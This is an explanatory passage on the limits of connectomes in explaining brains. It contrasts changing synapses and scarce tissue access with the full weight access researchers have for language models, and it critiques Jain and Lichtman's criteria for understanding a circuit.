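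Lifelong learning makes a brain harder to explain by its wiring. Training fixes a language model's weights before people use it, whereas an animal's synapses keep changing. A connectome records an animal's wiring at one moment and may not capture the changes in synaptic strength that store what it has learned. Even the eight genetically identical worms that researchers mapped in 2021 each had partly unique wiring. We could learn little about what one person knows from a map of another person's cortex.

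Researchers also have far less access to brains than to artificial networks. A cubic millimetre is far less than 1% of a mouse brain and about a millionth of a human one. Electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so researchers cannot map an animal's whole brain, change one connection and then watch the same animal behave. With an artificial network, they can read every weight exactly, compare checkpoints, delete any connection and run the network again on the same input.

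Wiring is therefore most useful for explaining small innate circuits with known cell types and functions, such as those for motion and heading in the fly. It is less useful for explaining the parts of the mammalian cortex that store what an animal has learned. A learning rule might explain those parts more briefly, but nobody knows the rule.

Jain and Lichtman want to judge understanding by whether a model can simulate a circuit's activity, predict the effects of damage and generate realistic new wiring. The first two would be major achievements for a mouse brain. Anyone with a language model's weights can already do both, by running the network and deleting units, without knowing how the model reaches its answers.
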